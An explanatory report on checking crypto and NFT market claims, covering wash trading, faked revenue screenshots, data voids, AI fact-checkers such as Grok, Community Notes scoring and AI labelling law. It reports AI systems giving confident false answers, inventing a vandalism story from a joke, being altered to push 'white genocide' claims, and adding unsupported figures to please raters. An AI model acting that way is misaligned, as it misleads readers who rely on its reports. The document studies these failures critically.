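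Recent estimates of wash trading vary widely between markets. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets. The median share of suspected wash trading was 0.97%, and the highest was 22.2%. These are lower bounds, because the method misses schemes that pass trades through several accounts. *Polymarket-v1 Database* looked for circular trades of up to five steps and reported a share of zero in every category, but it warns that its method is untested against confirmed cases.

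Wash trading makes up a much larger share of volume on unregulated crypto exchanges. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) summarises older research that put it at more than 70% of reported volume on average. There seems to be no comparable recent study of NFT marketplaces, but according to Forkast, CryptoSlam's site has offered a breakdown of ordinary and wash sales for each blockchain over the past day, week and month, so readers can look for the current share there.

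A sudden jump in volume while the price hardly moves is another warning sign. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of joke tokens, flagged days when volume rose by more than 500% and the price changed by less than 5%. It then found strong evidence of wash trading in detailed transaction data for 1,014 of the flagged cases, or 31%. The pattern is worth following up, but it doesn't prove wash trading on its own.

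### Named sources, repeated figures and screenshots

A named source supports a figure only if a reader can go to the source and find the same figure for the same date. The Blockchain.News item about FET cited eight data providers, and its price was still several times too high. A language model can write "according to CoinGecko" as easily as it writes a price, because both are common in market reports. A link helps the reader check, but not if it leads to a home page or to a live price that has since changed.

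Ten accounts with the same figure may all have copied it from one place. Shah warns that other AI systems can pick up a single hallucinated earnings figure from the web and repeat it. To check, a reader can search for the exact figure and look for the earliest post. If all ten accounts give "412 ETH across 96 sales" and none links to a record, the later posts add no evidence to the first.

Data services can also share a source. Moralis takes its floor prices mainly from OpenSea, so if both show 2.1 ETH, the two figures may come from one measurement. OpenSea's *Get trait floor prices* explains that the floor is the cheapest listing across all the marketplaces OpenSea collects from, so it can be lower than any listing on OpenSea itself.

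Screenshots of revenue are weak evidence because they are easy to fake. Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* (2026) describes invented success stories with precise incomes, such as $34,850 a month, and pictures of a sales dashboard from the payment company Stripe. A person can change the numbers on a real dashboard in under a minute with tools built into the browser. Some websites generate fake revenue charts on request.

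Some fakes give themselves away:

- The picture leaves out the web address, the account name or the dates.
- It shows large sales but no refunds or failed payments.
- The revenue curve is perfectly smooth.

None of these signs is conclusive, because an honest seller may crop a picture for privacy and a careful faker can add a few refunds. A screen recording of someone reloading the page proves little more, because a browser can load an altered copy from the person's own computer.

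Tom's Guide reports that people who buy online businesses ask for read-only access to the Stripe account and compare it with bank deposits. Ordinary readers can't demand that, so they will usually have to rate an income screenshot "unsupported". For a sale on a blockchain, they can ask for the transaction ID, which anyone can look up. An account that has a record of the sale can provide the ID as easily as a picture.

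### Judge the stated cause last

Readers can check the claimed cause after the figures, since a price rise that didn't happen needs no explanation. If the constructed post had added "as big collectors return", the sales history could show whether the buyers' wallets had held works from the collection before, but not why the buyers came back or whether one person controlled several of the wallets.

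Timing can rule out a cause, because news that came out at noon can't have moved a price at 10 a.m. Another quick test is to compare the asset with similar ones. On 1 December 2026, CoinGecko showed FET up 15.0% over seven days and tokens in the same category up 8.6%, while the crypto market as a whole was down 0.5%. A recap that compared FET only with the whole market could credit the entire rise to one announcement by the project and miss whatever was lifting the other tokens in its category.

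Neither test can prove that a cause is right. Unless the writer has evidence from the buyers or from a careful comparison, a fair reader would accept the price and mark the explanation as unsupported.

### A checklist by time needed

The times are rough and assume a post about one collection or token.

| Time | Check |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Does the post name the asset, period and venue? Does it link to a page with the same figure? |
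| 2 minutes | Are the sums possible? Work out the average and the earlier price. |
| 5 minutes | Look up the most specific claim by contract address, and see whether the item went straight back to the seller. |
| 10 minutes | Compare the total on two services for the same period, and find out what each one counts. |
| 30 minutes | Count the individual sales, or trace a repeated figure to its earliest post. |
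| An hour or more | Test the stated cause, or ask the account for records of a private sale or revenue. |

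## Who should do the checking: readers, AI systems, crowds or platforms

Looking up one sale takes about five minutes. If 1,000 readers of the same post each did it, they would spend about 83 hours checking a single number, and most people who scroll past a market recap won't spend even five minutes. An AI assistant could instead check the figure on request, volunteers could attach a correction for everyone to see, or platforms and lawmakers could step in. Researchers have studied all of these options, but mostly for political news, health claims and viral pictures, and rarely for market figures.

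### Readers: training helps a little, and searching can backfire

Professional fact-checkers usually leave an unfamiliar web page quickly to see what other sites report about its publisher, a habit called lateral reading. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled experiments that taught people to judge sources by this and three other methods. On average, the training raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 66th percentile of an untrained group. Lateral reading had the largest effects. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small loss (−0.33) to a large gain (1.17).

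The effects were larger in schools and universities, where a teacher can make people practise. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a randomised trial across an urban school district, found that students who had the lessons got significantly better at judging online content.

Results for the general public are weaker. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested 2,666 adults in a nationally representative German trial. One group learned lateral reading to judge news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence on specific claims. Both got slightly better at telling good information from bad, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later all the groups, including the untrained one, had improved, and there was no longer a detectable difference between them.

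Nobody in that trial got measurably worse, but Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that searching made people more likely to believe false stories. They ran five experiments in the United States with popular, mostly new articles, which professional fact-checkers rated at the same time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of articles people rated as true.

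| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, articles under 48 hours old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3. As 2, but 3 to 6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, but only COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

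Searching seems to have made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to "true" after a search. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed the article changed their answer to "false".

The fifth experiment, which used a browser extension to record participants' search results, suggests why. The effect appeared among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues call the underlying problem a data void, a topic on which a search engine finds little except the rumour and its copies. People often reached one by searching in the rumour's own words. When they pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared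 with 21% of other searches. For an article claiming that the US faced an "engineered famine", 63% of searches with "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable results, compared with none of the searches with "famine" alone.

People chose their own search terms, so this comparison doesn't prove that the terms changed anyone's mind. Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

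### Does a primary record avoid the problem?

An invented market figure is a clear example of a data void, because people rarely write articles to report that a made-up sale didn't happen. A search for "412 ETH across 96 sales" may return only the post and pages that copied it. A reader who treats those results as confirmation makes the same mistake as participants in Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

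Checking the blockchain record should avoid this. The reader searches by contract address instead of the post's wording, and the record stays the same however many accounts repeat the false price. If the record shows no sale of item #4471, that is much stronger evidence against the post than the lack of an article about the sale.

This reasoning is plausible but apparently untested. The experiments used news articles, and none of them sent people to a transaction, a filing or an exchange's trade data. Record lookups also have pitfalls, such as copycat contracts and wash trades. A fair trial would give people a mix of real and invented recaps and randomly assign each person to use a search engine, follow written steps for opening the record, or judge unaided. Because a method that most people abandon won't protect many of them, the trial should count how many finish the lookup as well as how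 many reach the right verdict.

### AI assistants: fast, persuasive and often vague about sources

On X, users can tag the platform's assistant, Grok, under a post, ask "is this true?" and get a public reply. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1.67 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Economics was among the main subjects. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and found a median wait of 59 seconds for a reply.

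It is harder to say how often the replies are right. In "@Grok Is This True?", Grok's ratings of 100 posts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren report that a later version of that research, using 188 posts, put the figures at 57.9% for the Grok-3 model and 59.3% for the humans. In the later version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another, but these were posts they often disagreed about. Two people who look up the last sale of #4471 on Etherscan should agree nearly every time, so an assistant that matched them only 58% of the time would be useless for checking sales.

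AI assistants' answers influence readers, which is good when the assistant is right. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks by AI assistants made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested an older model and found that its fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

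From February 2026, Full Fact put neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, shortly before it published its own findings. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards, when it repeated the questions to see whether the models had picked up its corrections. Many of these entries cover more than one model, so the models gave more than 39 wrong answers. Some corrections worked only in part. For example, Grok withdrew a made-up quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

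Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Most of the errors concern pictures and videos, and none concerns a market price. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its own website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also pointed out that the test didn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT, and that the questions linked to social media posts instead of supplying the pictures. These are fair objections to treating the trial as a measure of the newest chatbots, but it does show that a reader can ask a reasonable question and get a confident, wrong answer.

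### Memory, posts or the record

An AI assistant asked whether #4471 really sold for 38 ETH yesterday can answer "Yes, #4471 sold for 38 ETH" whether or not it has checked independently. An assistant that answers from memory can't know, just as a posting agent without data can't. One that searches social media may find ten accounts repeating the figure and mistake them for ten sources. Only an assistant that opens the transaction makes an independent check. It can read the price, the date and both wallets, and can give the reader the transaction ID.

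Readers often can't tell which kind of answer Grok has given them. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Grok also draws on live discussion on X, which is risky when posts are wrong or meant as jokes. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes a case from April 2024, when users joked that a basketball player who kept missing was "throwing bricks". Grok then reported that police were investigating him for vandalising homes with bricks. Blockchain.News similarly presented a joke about dating as a market rally.

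AI systems check claims much better when they are given good evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Web search improved the models' performance only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the models' scores more than tripled on average. This gain is unsurprising because the summaries came close to containing the answer, but a sales record also contains the answer when the claim is about a market figure.

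A model can still misread a record. In one of Full Fact's examples, Grok presented a genuine Manchester City Council decision notice about a lease as evidence of early preparations for "Number 10 North", an unrelated government office. A model could also find a real transfer of #4471 and report it as a sale.

The wording of a question also affects how accurately chatbots answer it. In February 2026, researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about the same day's news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that many of the chatbots got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions right but did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. "Why did FET jump to $2.30?" is that kind of question. It is safer to ask what FET traded at, on which exchange and at what time, and to request a link.

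Readers who rely on an AI assistant to check claims may not learn to check them on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI reduced false beliefs but didn't build a lasting ability to spot misinformation. Over the four-week study, participants whose AI asked guiding questions tended to get better at detecting fake news unaided, while those whose AI gave the answer at the start tended to get worse. These are correlations in a small group, so participants who were better at detecting fake news may simply have had different conversations with the AI.

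### Checkers that compare a price with a feed

A program can check the simplest claims automatically. Chainlink's *CRE Fact-Checker*, a small project by the developer Max Karlsson, monitors one channel on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. When it detects a claim about the price of ether in dollars, it fetches the current price from CoinGecko, compares the two, and writes a fingerprint of the result to a blockchain so that nobody can alter it later.

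This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about the present price of ether. It can't settle a claim about yesterday's price unless the program also fetches old prices, and it can't settle a prediction until the predicted date. The project describes no check on sales, trading volumes or the reasons for a price change. Smaller tokens would each need a reliable feed, and many digital artworks have no continuous price because months can pass between sales. If the feed is wrong even for a minute, any wrong verdict it produces stays on the permanent record.

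### Crowds: how Community Notes picks a note

On X, volunteers can write a short correction with sources, called a Community Note, and other volunteers rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain the scoring, which in simplified form predicts each rating like this:

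rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates the viewpoints from past ratings, and in practice they line up closely with left and right in politics. For a note with a slant of 0.5, the last term adds 0.4 to the expected rating from someone with a viewpoint of 0.8 and subtracts 0.4 for someone at −0.8. If only people near 0.8 like the note, its slant explains their ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when people near −0.8 like it too, because slant can't explain approval from both groups. X displays the note once this score passes a threshold.

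The method also pulls every score towards zero, so a note needs enough ratings to overcome the pull. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum at about ten ratings. More than half of the undecided notes have fewer.

Displayed notes seem to work. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme at SpaceXAI and so have an interest in its success, cite outside research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Another study they cite found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. A third found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate.

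However, the notes come late. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median of 21 hours between a post and its first helpful note in data from spring 2025. If a post had already collected 80% of its eventual reposts by then, cutting the rest by 46% would reduce the total by only about 9%. Many of the trades that a claim about this morning's price might influence would also be over.

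Most posts never get a Community Note. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, and 3.3% had a displayed note. For posts about economy and business, the share was 2.8%. X also doesn't display notes that confirm a post, however helpful raters find them. The lack of a note on a market recap therefore doesn't show whether the recap is true, and note writers may never have read it.

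A note reaches far more people than an assistant's answer. Bobek and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer, while a note is visible to everyone who sees the post after the note goes up. A volunteer who spends five minutes checking a sales record could save thousands of readers from looking it up themselves.

### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, though human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Li and Bakker built such a system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. This advantage was smaller among raters further to the left or right, and it shrank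 more steeply on the right.

Even so, X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so about two thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to gather ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 versus 0.18), and the difference in how many would have qualified for display could be due to chance.

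Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that AI systems wrote an average of 11% of helpful notes in December 2025. By June 2026, a single system, SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, was writing 52% of them, according to Miller and colleagues. They also report that the daily number of displayed notes had grown by 86% by September 2026, so AI has widened coverage.

The Community Writer hasn't widened checking much for small markets. It uses a model to predict which posts will earn a displayed note, and on the larger feeds it skips posts that too few people are likely to see. This is a sensible way to save volunteers' time, but it means that a post about an obscure art collection, seen by 200 people who might buy into it, is among the last to be checked.

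The Community Writer drafts its notes with Grok models, one of them specially trained on what raters had found helpful. A Grok reply and an AI-written note that agree are therefore not two fully independent checks, although human raters have at least looked at the note. Those raters judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't the same as whether it is accurate. Li and Bakker measured only the ratings. There is reason to test the notes against records as well, because some models in El and Zou's experiments added more unsupported figures as they learned to please an audience.

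The scoring system is hard for one political camp to control, because "helpful" ratings from only one side count for little. Token holders might have more influence, since people on the left and the right can own the same token and all lose money if a note exposes an invented rally. If enough of them rated the note unhelpful, the software could count their shared financial interest as agreement across viewpoints. This risk is inferred from the design rather than from a documented case.

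### Platforms and law: what a label can do

Platforms can act on many accounts at once. X did so in January 2026, when it cut off the apps that paid people for crypto posts. A milder measure is to label accounts that post automatically, and X, then called Twitter, introduced such a label in 2022. The operator had to switch it on, and it linked the automated account to the account of whoever ran it. An operator who wants readers to think a person is writing has little reason to use the label.

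Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. That exception wouldn't cover a posting agent, whose posts get no such review, but a regulator would still have to decide whether last night's digital art sales are a matter of public interest. The Act also requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.

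The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2026 for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet the marking duty, so anyone relying on these rules should check the dates in the current text.

Even if AI labels were perfectly enforced, traders would learn only who wrote a post, not whether its price was right. People can also type false figures, and a well-designed posting agent can consistently publish correct ones. Coinbase's page labelled its recap of FET "AI generated", but that recap contained no numbers that could be wrong. If Blockchain.News had put the same label on its item about FET at $2.30, readers would still have had to look up the price to discover that it was several times too high.

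Labels might still make readers more careful, but the evidence is mixed. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that studies disagree about whether disclosing AI use changes how accurate people think a text is. Wack and Warren cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made people trust the unlabelled ones more. If only honest operators label their automated accounts, readers might similarly trust the unlabelled accounts more.

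### Comparing the four

| Checker | Speed | Cost | Coverage of small markets | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with the record | About five minutes for one sale | Each reader's own time | Good on public blockchains, poor for private sales | Repeated posts have no effect, but wash trades and copycat contracts can mislead |
| AI assistant | About a minute | Very little for the reader | Good only if it can open the right record | Weak if it relies on posts, and its owner can change how it answers |
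| Community Notes | Often most of a day | Volunteers' time, with about ten ratings per note | Poor, because few people see the post | Good against one political camp, untested against a token's holders |
| Label | Immediate, once in place | Low per post | The same for every market | Depends on the operator's honesty or on enforcement |

The entry about an assistant's owner has a precedent in Grok, which began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions in May 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to DW. Outsiders can also try to influence an assistant by filling the web with material for it to find. A transaction ID protects readers in both cases because anyone can look up the transaction without the assistant.

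For a small collection or token, either the reader or an assistant that can open the record should do the checking. Crowds are better suited to checking a false figure that has already gone viral, because enough people will rate a note about it and that note can reach a large audience. Labels can help readers decide which accounts to check first.

Operators could make most of this checking easier by linking to the transaction in each post about a sale. A reader could then open the record in seconds instead of five minutes, an AI assistant could read the record rather than rely on other posts, and a volunteer could write a note without having to work out which collection the account meant. A platform could require such links from automated accounts that post about sales on a blockchain. This rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on false figures, because software can test whether a link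 leads to a matching transaction.
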